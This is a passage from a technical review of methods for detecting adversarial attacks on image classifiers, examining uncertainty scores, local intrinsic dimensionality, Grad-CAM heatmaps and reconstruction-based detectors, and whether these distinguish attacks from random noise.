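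A clipping error spoiled the noise control. Pixel values were on a scale of 0 to 255, shifted to centre near zero, but the code clipped the noisy images to between 0 and 1. Nearly every value became 0 or 1, which destroyed most of the picture and made all the noisy images look alike. The network's mutual information on them was therefore very small, so attacked images scored higher because of the clipping rather than the attack.

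This error could account for all of the apparent success against BIM. If half the negative class was noisy and attacked images scored above every noisy image, the reported 0.728 would be the average of 1.0 against noisy images and 0.456 against clean ones. This assumption is probably too strong, since for FGSM with $\varepsilon = 5$ it would give an implausibly low 0.114 against clean images. Smith and Gal reported only the pooled values, so the true split is unknown.

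The remaining error weakened the attacks. The network already produced probabilities, but the attack library treated them as logits and applied the softmax function again. With two classes, the second softmax turns a probability of 99% into 73% and a probability of 100% into 73.1%. The attack therefore used a distorted loss.

After correcting all three errors, Feng and colleagues measured selective accuracy, which is the accuracy on the images that remain after the network rejects the most uncertain ones. If uncertainty revealed attacks, accuracy would rise as the network rejected more images. Accuracy stayed essentially flat even under the weakest attack, which was designed only to make the network misclassify images. Under stronger attacks it fell, which means the network was rejecting more clean images than attacked ones. Mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy.

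Feng and colleagues did not recalculate the ROC-AUC, so there is no corrected figure to compare with 0.728. They also did not report how attacked images compare with correctly made noisy ones. Their retest removes Smith and Gal's evidence that mutual information is higher under attack than under noise, but does not measure the actual difference.

### New tests on three datasets

Feng and colleagues also tested networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most accurate method available, because one buggy experiment with a crude approximation would not rule out the general idea. Smith and Gal had expected better approximations to make networks harder to fool, and they proved in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* that an idealised Bayesian network has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. Feng and colleagues compared Hamiltonian Monte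 Carlo with dropout, Bayes by Backprop and function-space variational inference, a newer method that approximates the distribution over the network's outputs and not just over its weights.

They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST. Half of each test set was clean and half attacked, and the network rejected images in order of predictive entropy. They summarized the results as selective accuracy averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the network classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked one wrongly, random rejection gives 50%. Feng and colleagues put the best possible value at 87.5% and the worst at 12.5%, assuming that accuracy changes linearly with the rejection rate. But after a perfect detector rejects a share $r$ of the images, accuracy is $0.5/(1-r)$ until it reaches 100%, so the limits are closer to 84.7%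 and 15.3%.

In the table, PGD is designed only to reduce accuracy, while PGD+ is also designed to lower uncertainty. The noise column gives the result when images with Gaussian noise replace the attacked half of the images, with $\sigma$ equal to the attack's $\varepsilon$.

| Dataset and method | Noise | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.95% | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
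| MNIST, dropout | 99.97% | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST, Bayes by Backprop | 99.98% | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| MNIST, function-space | 98.8% | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| FashionMNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 98.8% | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| FashionMNIST, dropout | 99.1% | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| FashionMNIST, Bayes by Backprop | 98.9% | 62.0% | 30.7% | 24.9% |
| FashionMNIST, function-space | 97.9% | 69.6% | 30.9% | 24.2% |
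| CIFAR-10, dropout | 99.4% | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Bayes by Backprop | 99.4% | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10, function-space | 99.0% | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

All three approximate methods did much worse than random rejection at detecting PGD attacks, even though the attacker did not try to avoid detection. Causing misclassification was enough to make the network more certain about attacked images than about clean ones, as the entropy bound would suggest. On CIFAR-10, PGD+ was at most about three points more effective than PGD, and in two of the table's rows it was slightly less effective.

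Under FGSM, by contrast, rejecting uncertain images improved accuracy. The scores were high partly because some attacks failed. The function-space network for CIFAR-10 still classified 43.9% of the attacked images correctly, so its selective accuracy was about 69% before it rejected any images. But the Bayes by Backprop network for MNIST classified only 2.6% of the attacked images correctly and still scored 75.0%, so rejecting uncertain images did remove many successful attacks.

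Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better than the other methods. PGD reduced its accuracy on MNIST to 0.57%, yet its uncertainty still detected these errors better than chance. On FashionMNIST, detection was close to chance. The method is so slow that its performance in a large network is hard to test. Feng and colleagues used a network with about 100,000 parameters, trained it on only 10,000 MNIST images, and could not run the method on CIFAR-10. They also kept just 100 samples of the weights, so even this network may fall somewhat short of the Bayesian ideal.

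These tests have two other limitations. They used only predictive entropy, because mutual information had shown no advantage in the cats-and-dogs retest, so they don't directly measure how mutual information ranks the images. They also used only one attack size per dataset, the standard one in robustness research. Feng and colleagues suggest studying how detection changes with smaller perturbations.

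### What the noise controls measured

The noise column doesn't provide the missing comparison, because selective accuracy can't show whether noise would trigger a detector. With noise of this size, the networks classified nearly all the images correctly, so accuracy stayed high no matter which ones they rejected. A network that was very uncertain about every noisy image would score about the same as one whose uncertainty was unaffected by the noise.

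Noise was sometimes harmful too. Feng and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks on MNIST and measured their average loss on the images they had not rejected. With dropout, the loss was 2.34 under noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ and 1.60 under FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. A network that gives each of ten digits the same probability has a loss of 2.30. Their smaller convolutional network with dropout had a loss of almost zero under the same noise, so the effect of noise depended heavily on the architecture.

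Another experiment did separate the effects of noise and attack on uncertainty. Feng and colleagues gave networks a mixture of familiar images and images from another dataset, such as house numbers for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The network should be more uncertain about the unfamiliar images and reject them first. It did so with or without added noise; average selective accuracy for dropout on CIFAR-10 was 78.2% with noise and 77.5% without. When PGD instead changed the unfamiliar images to lower their uncertainty, the network rejected nearly all the familiar images first, and the figure dropped to 15.3%, about the lowest value possible. An attacker can therefore also defeat a score meant only to recognise unusual inputs, while random noise with the same $\sigma$ barely affects it.

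### Wrong predictions that look normal

In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018), Grosse, Smith and colleagues showed that a Bayesian classifier can be wrong with no sign of it in its outputs. They used a Gaussian process classifier, whose uncertainty varies more smoothly than a neural network's, on five two-class tasks: spam filtering, two pairs of MNIST digits and two pairs of FashionMNIST items. They searched for small changes to the input that would make the classifier wrong with 0.95 confidence while its uncertainty stayed no higher than on the original. They succeeded every time, although confidence often fell just short of the target, at around 0.948.

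The attacker could keep uncertainty low with little or no increase in perturbation size. For the digits 3 and 8, the average perturbation size was 0.030 with the condition on uncertainty and 0.029 without it. For 1 and 9, it was 0.053 in both cases. A detector that checks uncertainty as well as confidence would therefore have made this attacker's task only slightly harder, if at all.

The same images also fooled a Bayesian neural network that wasn't used to create them. On clean data and under the C&W attack, this network tended to be uncertain when it was wrong and certain when it was right. This pattern often reversed on the images from the Gaussian process, with low uncertainty on errors and low confidence on some correct answers. The attacker didn't need access to the network's uncertainty, so keeping a detector secret may offer limited protection. Grosse and colleagues included no Gaussian-noise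 control, so their experiment can't show how noisy images would have scored. Their tasks were also small, and they optimised the Gaussian process on only 750 examples.

### Work since the retest

No published reply to Feng and colleagues seems to defend the original detector. Later research has mostly treated Bayesian networks as models that themselves need defending. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains Bayesian networks to resist attacks and includes PGD+ among its tests on MNIST. Adversarial training may also help protect uncertainty estimates. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) examined CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers that already resisted ordinary attacks, and found that their uncertainty was also harder to manipulate.

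Mutual information is still commonly used to recognise unfamiliar inputs that aren't adversarial. Even for this task, *Logit Disagreement* (2025) reports that mutual information has given promising results on standard datasets but not the best available, and that several methods have done better with scores based on a network's earlier layers.

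## Studies of 2025 and 2026: uncertainty that can fall under attack

The networks in Feng and colleagues' retest were fairly small, but uncertainty can also fall under attack in CLIP, a much larger model trained on images and captions. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP on 16 datasets, and on most of them predictive entropy was lower for attacked images than for clean ones. In a 2025 experiment on face classifiers, dropout variance instead rose sharply under attack.

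### Falling entropy in CLIP

CLIP can classify images without any training on the classes. It turns the image into a vector, along with a phrase for each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog". It then compares the image's vector with each phrase's vector by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. If $s_k$ is the similarity between the image and class $k$, the logit for that class is $s_k/\tau$. CLIP learns the temperature $\tau$ in training, and it can be as small as 0.01. At that temperature, a difference of 0.05 in similarity becomes a difference of 5 between two logits.

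Lu and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 1/255, or one brightness level. They used 100 steps of PGD, a version of C&W, and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that choose their own step sizes. Average accuracy over the 16 datasets fell from 64.5% to 3.5% under PGD, 4.1% under C&W and 0.5% under AutoAttack, though another table in the paper gives 5.6% for AutoAttack on the same network. All three attacks lowered entropy on most datasets, so the drop in entropy doesn't depend on one particular attack. The size of that drop varied between datasets.

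For example, suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to the correct class and 0.28 to each of four others. With $\tau = 0.01$, the correct class gets a probability of 65% and the entropy is 1.14 nats. If an attack lowers the similarity to the correct class to 0.25 and raises the similarity to one of the others to 0.33, that wrong class gets a probability of 98% and the entropy falls to 0.12 nats.

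CLIP's predictions on clean images are often uncertain, especially when a dataset has many similar classes, so their entropy is often high before any attack. A strong attack lowers it by pushing the prediction towards one wrong class, as Smith and Gal's entropy bound would suggest. A detector that flags high entropy would therefore tend to flag clean images before attacked ones. Flagging low entropy instead would catch more attacks, but it would also flag the clean photographs with the most certain predictions.

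### Data and model uncertainty from one prediction

Lu and colleagues also split CLIP's uncertainty into data uncertainty and model uncertainty, the aleatoric and epistemic kinds. They did this without dropout or any other sampling. They treated the similarities as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities:

$$\alpha_k = e^{(s_k+1)/\tau'}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_k \alpha_k$$

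Data uncertainty is the average entropy of the class probabilities drawn from this distribution. Model uncertainty, with $C$ classes, is

$$\frac{C}{\alpha_0 + C}$$

This quantity is very different from mutual information. It is low whenever the image is similar enough to the class descriptions, even if the best match is wrong. An attack can therefore lower it by making the image resemble a wrong class more closely than it resembled the right one. In the example above, with $\tau' = 0.07$, the attack raises $\alpha_0$ by about 7%.

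With a temperature of 0.01, model uncertainty is almost zero for every image and data uncertainty is practically the same as predictive entropy. Lu and colleagues therefore kept 0.01 for data uncertainty but used 0.07 for model uncertainty. This can change which images rank as more uncertain, although they argue that it changes only the size of the values. For example, suppose one image has similarities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10 to three classes, and another has 0.25 to all three. The first image has the larger $\alpha_0$ at 0.01 but the smaller one at 0.07.

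The researchers report that attacks distort both kinds of uncertainty, but they don't claim that model uncertainty consistently falls. The strongest evidence for a drop is in ordinary predictive entropy, which doesn't depend on the Dirichlet interpretation.

### What the retraining changed

To correct the false confidence, Lu and colleagues retrained CLIP's image encoder on attacked images from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Their loss has two terms. The first rewards the correct class on the attacked image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the Dirichlet distributions for the attacked image and its clean original differ.

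| Training | Average accuracy, clean | Average accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.5% | 0.5% |
| Correct class on attacked images only | 43.8% | 28.7% |
| Also match the class probabilities | 45.1% | 28.8% |
| Also match the Dirichlet distributions | 54.2% | 30.6% |

Matching the Dirichlet distributions recovered about half of the clean accuracy lost in the simplest retraining. Matching only the class probabilities helped much less, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the softmax discarding the overall size of the similarities. The retraining also made entropy drop less under attack. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the retrained network was more uncertain than the original.

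The method did poorly on satellite photographs and on microscope images of tissue. On the satellite photographs, its accuracy under PGD was 3.0%, compared with 11.9% for the simplest retraining. The original CLIP was already unreliable on these two datasets, so its predictions on clean images were hardly worth preserving.

This kind of training makes the network's confidence more trustworthy, but it doesn't help detect attacks. The second term of the loss reaches zero only when the attacked image and its clean original have identical Dirichlet distributions, and therefore identical uncertainty. If the training worked perfectly, no threshold on uncertainty could separate the two.

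### Rising uncertainty in face classifiers

The opposite result comes from a side experiment in *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2025), a preprint about repairing bias in image and text models. The experiment used MC dropout with 50 passes on two sets of face photographs, CelebA and FairFace.

| Images | Accuracy | Mean dropout variance | Calibration error |
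|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, clean | 89.7% | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| CelebA, BIM | 0.5% | 0.083 | 0.231 |
| FairFace, clean | 88.3% | 0.016 | 0.034 |
| FairFace, FGSM | 2.1% | 0.201 | 0.427 |

The variance rose about ninefold under BIM and thirteenfold under FGSM. Mohammad and Bayazıt conclude that it could serve as a warning sign in a working system, without examples labelled as attacks.

The last column helps explain the rise. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, measured over groups of images with similar confidence. It can't be smaller than the gap between overall confidence and overall accuracy, so average confidence on CelebA must have been about 90% on clean images and at most 24% under BIM. On FairFace, it was at most 45% under FGSM, so these attacks left the classifiers with wrong answers and low confidence.

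That calculation relies on the standard definition of calibration error and on a classifier that picks one of many classes. The preprint describes a softmax over 40 facial attributes, which is an odd choice because a face can have several of them at once. If the classifier had made a separate yes-or-no prediction for each attribute, its confidence could not have been below 50%, so a calibration error of 0.231 at 0.5% accuracy would have been impossible.

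It is also unclear which output the variance refers to. The value of 0.201 can't be the average variance of the 40 class probabilities, since that average can't exceed 0.025. If it is the variance of a single probability, it is close to the maximum of about 0.25, and the passes would have to disagree almost completely. For example, 28% of them could give a class a probability near 1 and the rest a probability near 0.

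In the same preprint, variance also rose without an attack. A toxic-comment classifier had a mean variance of 0.007 on ordinary test comments and 0.061 on comments from another dataset, again about a ninefold rise. The attack result came from a different model, so the comparison is loose, but a ninefold rise alone wouldn't show that someone had attacked the system.

### Why uncertainty moved in opposite directions

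| | Lu and colleagues | Mohammad and Bayazıt |
|---|---|---|
| Model | CLIP, not trained on the test classes | Classifiers trained on labelled faces |
| Attack | PGD, C&W and AutoAttack, 100 steps | BIM on CelebA, FGSM on FairFace |
| Largest change to a pixel | 1/255 | About 23/255 or 46/255 |
| Measure | Entropy of one prediction | Variance over 50 dropout passes |
| Effect of attack | Lower on most of 16 datasets | Higher on both datasets |
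| Gaussian noise control | None | None |

The attack size in the face experiment is uncertain because the preprint gives $\varepsilon = 0.18$ without stating the scale. Its images have pixel values from −1 to 1, so 0.18 would be about 23/255 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. If $\varepsilon$ is already on the usual scale, it is about 46/255.

Uncertainty rose under the larger attacks and fell under the smaller ones, a difference that size alone doesn't explain. A larger limit lets an iterative attack move further past the decision boundary, which should make the network more confident, as it did with BIM-B in Feinman and colleagues' experiment. FGSM takes only one step, so at the larger size it may have overshot into a region where the dropout passes give different predictions. The result for BIM is harder to explain. The preprint doesn't give the number or length of its steps, so the attack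 may have stopped before the network became confident in a wrong answer.

Another difference is that dropout variance on the clean faces started close to its minimum of zero and had little room to fall, whereas CLIP's entropy could move in either direction. Entropy can also be high when dropout variance is zero, for example if a clean image resembles several classes and every dropout pass gives the same probabilities. An attack on such an image could lower the entropy and raise the variance if it made most passes confident, but in different classes.

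The best-supported explanation is that the attacks left the models with different levels of confidence. CLIP became confident in wrong answers, while the calibration figures suggest that the face classifiers did not. A proper test would apply both measures to one network, under the same attack at several perturbation sizes. An attacker can also choose whether uncertainty rises or falls, since *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* shows that small perturbations can push a Bayesian model's uncertainty in either direction.

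Neither experiment included a noise control, so neither shows whether attacks affect uncertainty differently from random noise of the same size. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' detection test on CLIP also compared attacked images only with clean ones. For the attack on CLIP, matched noise would have $\sigma = 1/255$, or an L2 norm of about 1.5 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. If CLIP responds almost linearly over such a short distance, the attack could change one class's lead over another a few hundred times as much as the noise. Matched noise should then leave entropy almost unchanged, and attacked images would have lower entropy than noisy ones on most of the datasets. These experiments don't test this prediction, which is based on geometry.

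### Ranking errors on CIFAR-10

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, July 2026) is a benchmark that compared seven ways of training networks to resist attacks. It measured uncertainty on clean, attacked and corrupted images, but its purpose was to test how well each network could refuse the images it would get wrong.

Their main score is the AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve. The generalised risk is the share of all images that the network both accepts and misclassifies, and the AUGRC averages this share over all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that, of two random images, the first is misclassified and ranks as less uncertain than the second. If the network's accuracy is $a$ and $A$ is the ROC-AUC for telling errors from correct predictions, then

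$$\text{AUGRC} = a(1-a)(1-A) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The first term covers pairs in which the second image is correctly classified. In the second term both are wrong, and the first is the less uncertain one half of the time. Any published accuracy and AUGRC therefore determine the ROC-AUC. The table does this for standard adversarial training with basic data augmentation, on a large convolutional network:

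| CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy | AUGRC | ROC-AUC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.1% | 2.79% | 86.7% |
| AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | 51.6% | 12.32% | 97.5% |
| Corrupted | 76.1% | 5.58% | 85.0% |

Uncertainty appears to identify errors best under attack, probably more because of how AutoAttack works than because of the network. AutoAttack's standard code returns the original image when none of its attacks succeeds. The correct predictions in that row would then come from unperturbed images that are hard to attack, and the errors from successfully attacked ones, which would make the two groups easy to separate.

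PGD perturbs every image, including those it fails to break, and the uncertainty ranking is worse than under AutoAttack. With a different augmentation, which masks out random squares, Sournac and colleagues report an AUGRC of 15.54% under 100 steps of PGD and 12.20% under AutoAttack. Accuracy was 52.1% under AutoAttack and should be at least that high under PGD, the weaker attack. These figures imply a ROC-AUC of at most about 84% under PGD, compared with 97% under AutoAttack.

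Under AutoAttack, uncertainty still separates correct from incorrect predictions, with a ROC-AUC above 90% for all seven methods under basic augmentation. Sournac and colleagues' statement that it no longer does so under attack is therefore too strong for AutoAttack. But a method with a high ROC-AUC can still make a few very confident errors, which matter a great deal to a system with a strict error limit. With a risk limit of 5%, one of the stronger existing methods could accept only 26% of the images under AutoAttack, while a perfect ranking would have let it accept at least 55%.

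Better resistance to attacks did not always bring a better ranking. On average across clean and attacked images and four kinds of augmentation, a newer method, IKL-AT, was more accurate than standard adversarial training (69.9% against 68.1%), but its AUGRC was slightly worse (8.00% against 7.85%). The researchers' own method had an accuracy of 71.8% and an AUGRC of 6.52%. Like the retraining of CLIP, it uses Dirichlet distributions and trains the network to give similar ones for clean and attacked images.

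All of these scores measure how well uncertainty identifies wrong predictions, not how well it identifies attacks. A detector that flagged exactly the network's errors in the table would flag 48.4% of the images under AutoAttack, because the network classifies the rest correctly. It would also flag 14.9% of the clean images and 23.9% of the corrupted ones. As an attack detector, its ROC-AUC would be only 0.67 against clean images and 0.62 against corrupted ones.

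The corrupted images can't serve as a matched-noise control either. They come from CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, including Gaussian noise, blur and weather effects, at five levels of severity. The benchmark's corruption score averages over all kinds and levels, so it doesn't isolate Gaussian noise. The levels are also fixed in advance, so the noise doesn't have the same length as the attacks.

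## Detectors meant to ignore noisy images: hidden layers and reconstruction

A detector can also look for attacks in a network's hidden layers, or check how well a second network reconstructs the image. Three studies from 2018 to 2023 tested these approaches on both noisy and attacked images, aiming to avoid false alarms on harmless noise.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues proposed a score based on how an image's neighbours are spread around it. If points fill a flat sheet evenly, doubling the radius around one of them takes in four times as many neighbours. In three dimensions it takes in eight times as many. The growth in the number of neighbours therefore shows how many dimensions the data has locally. The researchers estimate this local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

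$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_i \log(r_k/r_i)}$$

Four neighbours at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give an estimate of 1.7, while distances of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1 give 10.5. A high estimate means the neighbours are all about equally far away.

LID depends only on the ratios between distances, so it can separate points that have the same kernel density. In an illustration by Ma and colleagues, a normal and an adversarial point have equal density and the same average distance to their neighbours, but the LID estimate is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

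Ma and colleagues expect attacked images to score higher partly because an attack can change every pixel, which takes the image off the low-dimensional manifold of natural images, but Gaussian noise does this too. They also argue that an attacked image has neighbours from more than one class, which together span more dimensions than neighbours from a single class. This should be less true of noisy images, because noise rarely moves an image towards another class.

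If so, the difference should appear late in the network, where the classes are well separated. In a 12-layer network for CIFAR-10, LID distinguished images attacked with C&W only in the dense layers near the output, and most clearly at the final softmax layer, where clean and noisy images had almost identical scores.

The detector combines the LID estimates from all layers using logistic regression. For each batch of 100 clean images, the researchers made an attacked batch and a noisy batch with perturbations of the same size, and measured distances to the clean batch. They trained the detector to flag only the attacked images and tested it on equal numbers of clean, noisy and attacked images.

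The reported ROC-AUC is therefore the average of the values against clean and noisy images. Since neither can exceed 100%, a pooled value of $A$ means that the value against noisy images is at least $2A - 100\%$. The last column of the table gives this minimum:

| Dataset and attack | Mean L2 norm | Density and uncertainty combined | LID | LID against noisy images, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
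| MNIST, FGSM | 6.26 | 82.4% | 96.9% | 93.8% |
| SVHN, FGSM | 7.09 | 86.9% | 97.6% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 2.74 | 70.4% | 82.4% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM-A | 0.48 | 81.3% | 82.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM-B | 3.39 | 98.9% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10, C&W | 0.37 | 93.8% | 98.9% | 97.9% |

The SVHN result is strong evidence that LID can separate attacks from noise. Noise of that length changes a typical pixel by about 33 of its 255 brightness levels, so the noisy images were clearly different from the clean ones. For C&W on CIFAR-10, matched noise changes a typical pixel by less than two levels, which makes it a much weaker control. Like Feinman and colleagues' experiment, the test also doesn't distinguish detecting attacks from detecting errors.

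### Later tests of LID

Ma and colleagues did not present LID as a complete defence, but they tried an adaptive attack that also aimed to lower the LID score. The attack failed on at least 95% of images from each dataset. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that attacks made without knowledge of the detector could still evade it by making the network confident in the wrong class.

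Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested whether training on high-confidence attacks would help. C&W has a setting for how far the wrong class's logit must lead. They trained a separate detector for each setting and tested it on the same attack, which should favour the defender:

| Required lead | CIFAR-10: ROC-AUC | CIFAR-10: attacks detected | MNIST: ROC-AUC | MNIST: attacks detected |
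|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 89.2% | 89.2% | 58.6% |
| 20 | 83.2% | 43.2% | 78.6% | 36.8% |
| 40 | 82.9% | 40.4% | 81.9% | 48.9% |

A single detector trained on all the settings together performed worse. On CIFAR-10, it detected only 44.6% of the attacks that required no lead.

The geometry of the softmax layer may explain why confident attacks are harder to detect. A batch of 100 images from ten classes contains about ten of each class, so an image's 20 nearest neighbours must include some from other classes. If the network classifies an image with near certainty, its softmax vector might be 0.01 away from those of ten images of its own class and 1.41 away from those of ten others, which gives a LID estimate of 0.4. An image on the boundary between two classes is about 0.71 away from confident images of both, so its neighbours are all equally far away and its LID estimate is very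 high. If an attack continues until the network is almost certain of the wrong class, the estimate falls back to about 0.4, like that of a genuine image of that class.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the detector also uses earlier layers. Those layers may be why it caught BIM-B so reliably, although BIM-B also continues well past the boundary.

Lu, Chen and Yu also attacked a different network and passed the resulting images to the network with the detector. For C&W with a required lead of 40 on MNIST, the detector caught 36% of the attacked images, and the network classified only 5% of the attacked images correctly. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught 18%, but most of the attacks had failed, since the network classified 84% of the images correctly.

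*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) compared eight detectors and kept noisy images in the negative class when training LID. Over 17 to 19 attacks per dataset, LID detected an average of 76% of attacked images on MNIST, 67% on CIFAR-10, 59% on SVHN and 46% on Tiny ImageNet. The combined density and uncertainty detector detected between 31% and 53%. LID's average false-positive rate was 1.2% on MNIST and between 8% and 11% on the other datasets. For five of the attacks on Tiny ImageNet, LID flagged no images. This probably happened because two thirds of its training images were clean or noisy, so if it couldn't separate them from attacked images, it would make the fewest errors by flagging nothing.

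Results on larger networks were even more uneven. In *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2023) tested LID on ImageNet and measured a ROC-AUC of 100% against PGD, but only 62% against C&W and 60% against DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They did not use the softmax layer, where images close to the boundary should stand out most.

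Lorenz and colleagues' own method, multiLID, keeps the $k$ log ratios separate instead of adding them up, and passes them to a random forest, which combines many decision trees. MultiLID reached 100% against all six attacks on three datasets. But they trained and tested it only on clean and attacked images, so the result doesn't show whether it ignores noise. They also trained a separate detector for each attack, and say they don't claim to have solved the problem. *GradID* (2025) later applied intrinsic dimension to gradients.

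### NoiseCAM and changes in heatmaps

Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues (2023), in *NoiseCAM*, compared the effects of attacks and noise on each convolutional layer of VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights. They used Grad-CAM, a method that produces a heatmap of the image areas that contribute most to the score of a chosen class. For each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the heatmap $H(x)$ of the original image and that of the perturbed image $x'$:

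$$\frac{H(x)\cdot H(x')}{\lVert H(x)\rVert\,\lVert H(x')\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the two heatmaps have the same pattern, and a lower value means a larger deviation.

The researchers gave the Gaussian noise the same mean and standard deviation as each adversarial perturbation, so its L2 norm is also about the same, at least before clipping. The attacks came from DLFuzz, a testing tool that searches for perturbations which change the prediction and activate many neurons. Because DLFuzz is designed to disturb the hidden layers, its attacks may cause larger deviations there than ordinary attacks do.

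Deviations were larger under attack than under noise and tended to increase in deeper layers. But some layers reacted to both attacks and noise, especially the first convolutional layer of the fifth block. When the researchers scaled the perturbations to between 25% and 400% of their original size, the deviation was larger at 25% than at 200% or 400%, so it did not grow steadily with the size of the attack.

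They call a layer compromised if an attack makes it deviate more than the median deviation under noise. By definition, half of the noisy images also exceed this median. The weakest attacks compromised a layer about 40% of the time, so they passed the threshold less often than noise did. The highest rate was about 80%, so a detector with this threshold would catch at most about 80% of attacks while flagging half of the noisy images.

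The choice of class for the heatmaps may also matter. *Grad-CAM* (2016) shows an attacked photograph of a dog and a cat that VGG-16 classified as an airliner with more than 99.99% confidence, yet the heatmaps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the right animals. Tan and colleagues say only that they used a selected category. If they drew each heatmap for the predicted class, much of the deviation could come from comparing heatmaps for two different classes. Noise would then cause less deviation because it seldom changes the prediction.

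They found deviation unreliable as a detector and developed NoiseCAM as an alternative. NoiseCAM compares two heatmaps for the predicted class. One gives each feature map a single weight, and the other weights every position separately. Subtracting the second set of weights from the first is meant to leave only the adversarial pattern. A clustering algorithm then counts the separate patches that remain, and NoiseCAM flags the image if there are more than three.

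In the paper's examples, the map was blank for clean and noisy images. NoiseCAM was more accurate overall than the deviation method, but its true-negative rate was lower, so it flagged a larger share of the unattacked images. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that NoiseCAM does not respond to Gaussian noise.

The researchers started with 5,000 ImageNet photographs but found attacks within their size limit for only 48% of them. The results therefore describe the images that were easiest to attack. If these lie closer to the decision boundary than the rest, they may also be unusually sensitive to noise. No published study appears to have retested NoiseCAM.

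### Reconstruction from the predicted class

Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2021), in *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise*, used a conditional variational autoencoder that compresses each image into 128 numbers and has separate weights for each class. They trained it on clean images and their correct classes. At test time, it receives the image $x$ and the class $c$ that the classifier predicted, and produces a reconstruction $\hat x_c$. The score is the squared reconstruction error:

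$$\lVert x - \hat x_c\rVert_2^2$$

If an attack makes the classifier label a cat as a dog, the autoencoder uses the weights it learned from dogs, so its output looks more like a dog and the reconstruction error is large. Mild noise seldom changes the predicted class, so the autoencoder still uses the right weights and the error rises only slightly. On CIFAR-10, the noise in this experiment had an expected squared length of about 1.0, so if the reconstruction leaves out the noise entirely, the noise adds only about 1.0 to the score on average.

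The table gives the ROC-AUC for telling each kind of image from clean ones, so a good detector should be near 0.5 for noise and near 1 for attacks:

| Images | MNIST: misclassified | MNIST: ROC-AUC | CIFAR-10: misclassified | CIFAR-10: ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.2% | 0.50 | 8.9% | 0.50 |
| Random noise | 2.3% | 0.52 | 9.4% | 0.51 |
| FGSM | 90.8% | 0.99 | 40.0% | 0.91 |
| FGSM with an L2 limit | 53.3% | 0.95 | 34.2% | 0.63 |
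| PGD | 82.1% | 0.97 | 99.2% | 0.78 |
| C&W | 100% | 0.98 | 100% | 0.86 |
| DeepFool | 97.3% | 0.96 | 93.9% | 0.75 |

The detector almost completely ignored this noise. It caught most attacks on MNIST but was much weaker on CIFAR-10. Kalaria and colleagues also report the lowest possible sum of the false-positive rate, the false-negative rate and the classifier's error on clean images, which was 0.59 for PGD on CIFAR-10. Subtracting the clean error leaves 0.50, so even the best threshold might miss 25% of attacks and flag 25% of clean images.

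However, the noise was weaker than the attacks. It was drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so it was about 58% as long as an FGSM perturbation with the same $\varepsilon$. On MNIST, $\varepsilon$ was 0.1 for noise and 0.15 for FGSM, which made the attack about 2.6 times as long. Noise as long as the attack would have added more to the reconstruction error.

Using the class does seem to help. The researchers also tested the detector from MagNet, an earlier defence whose autoencoder receives only the image. On the same MNIST noise, its ROC-AUC was 0.61, so it was more likely to mistake noise for an attack.

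They also tried an adaptive attack that lowered the reconstruction error while aiming for a wrong class. Giving more weight to evasion made the attack harder to detect but less likely to change the prediction. These results all come from the detector's developers.

Because the score depends on the predicted class, the detector mainly responds to wrong predictions. It should also flag many of the 8.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images that the classifier gets wrong, as well as images with noise strong enough to change the prediction. It would probably miss most failed attacks, since the autoencoder would still receive the correct class.

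## Adding Gaussian noise to a suspect image and watching the output

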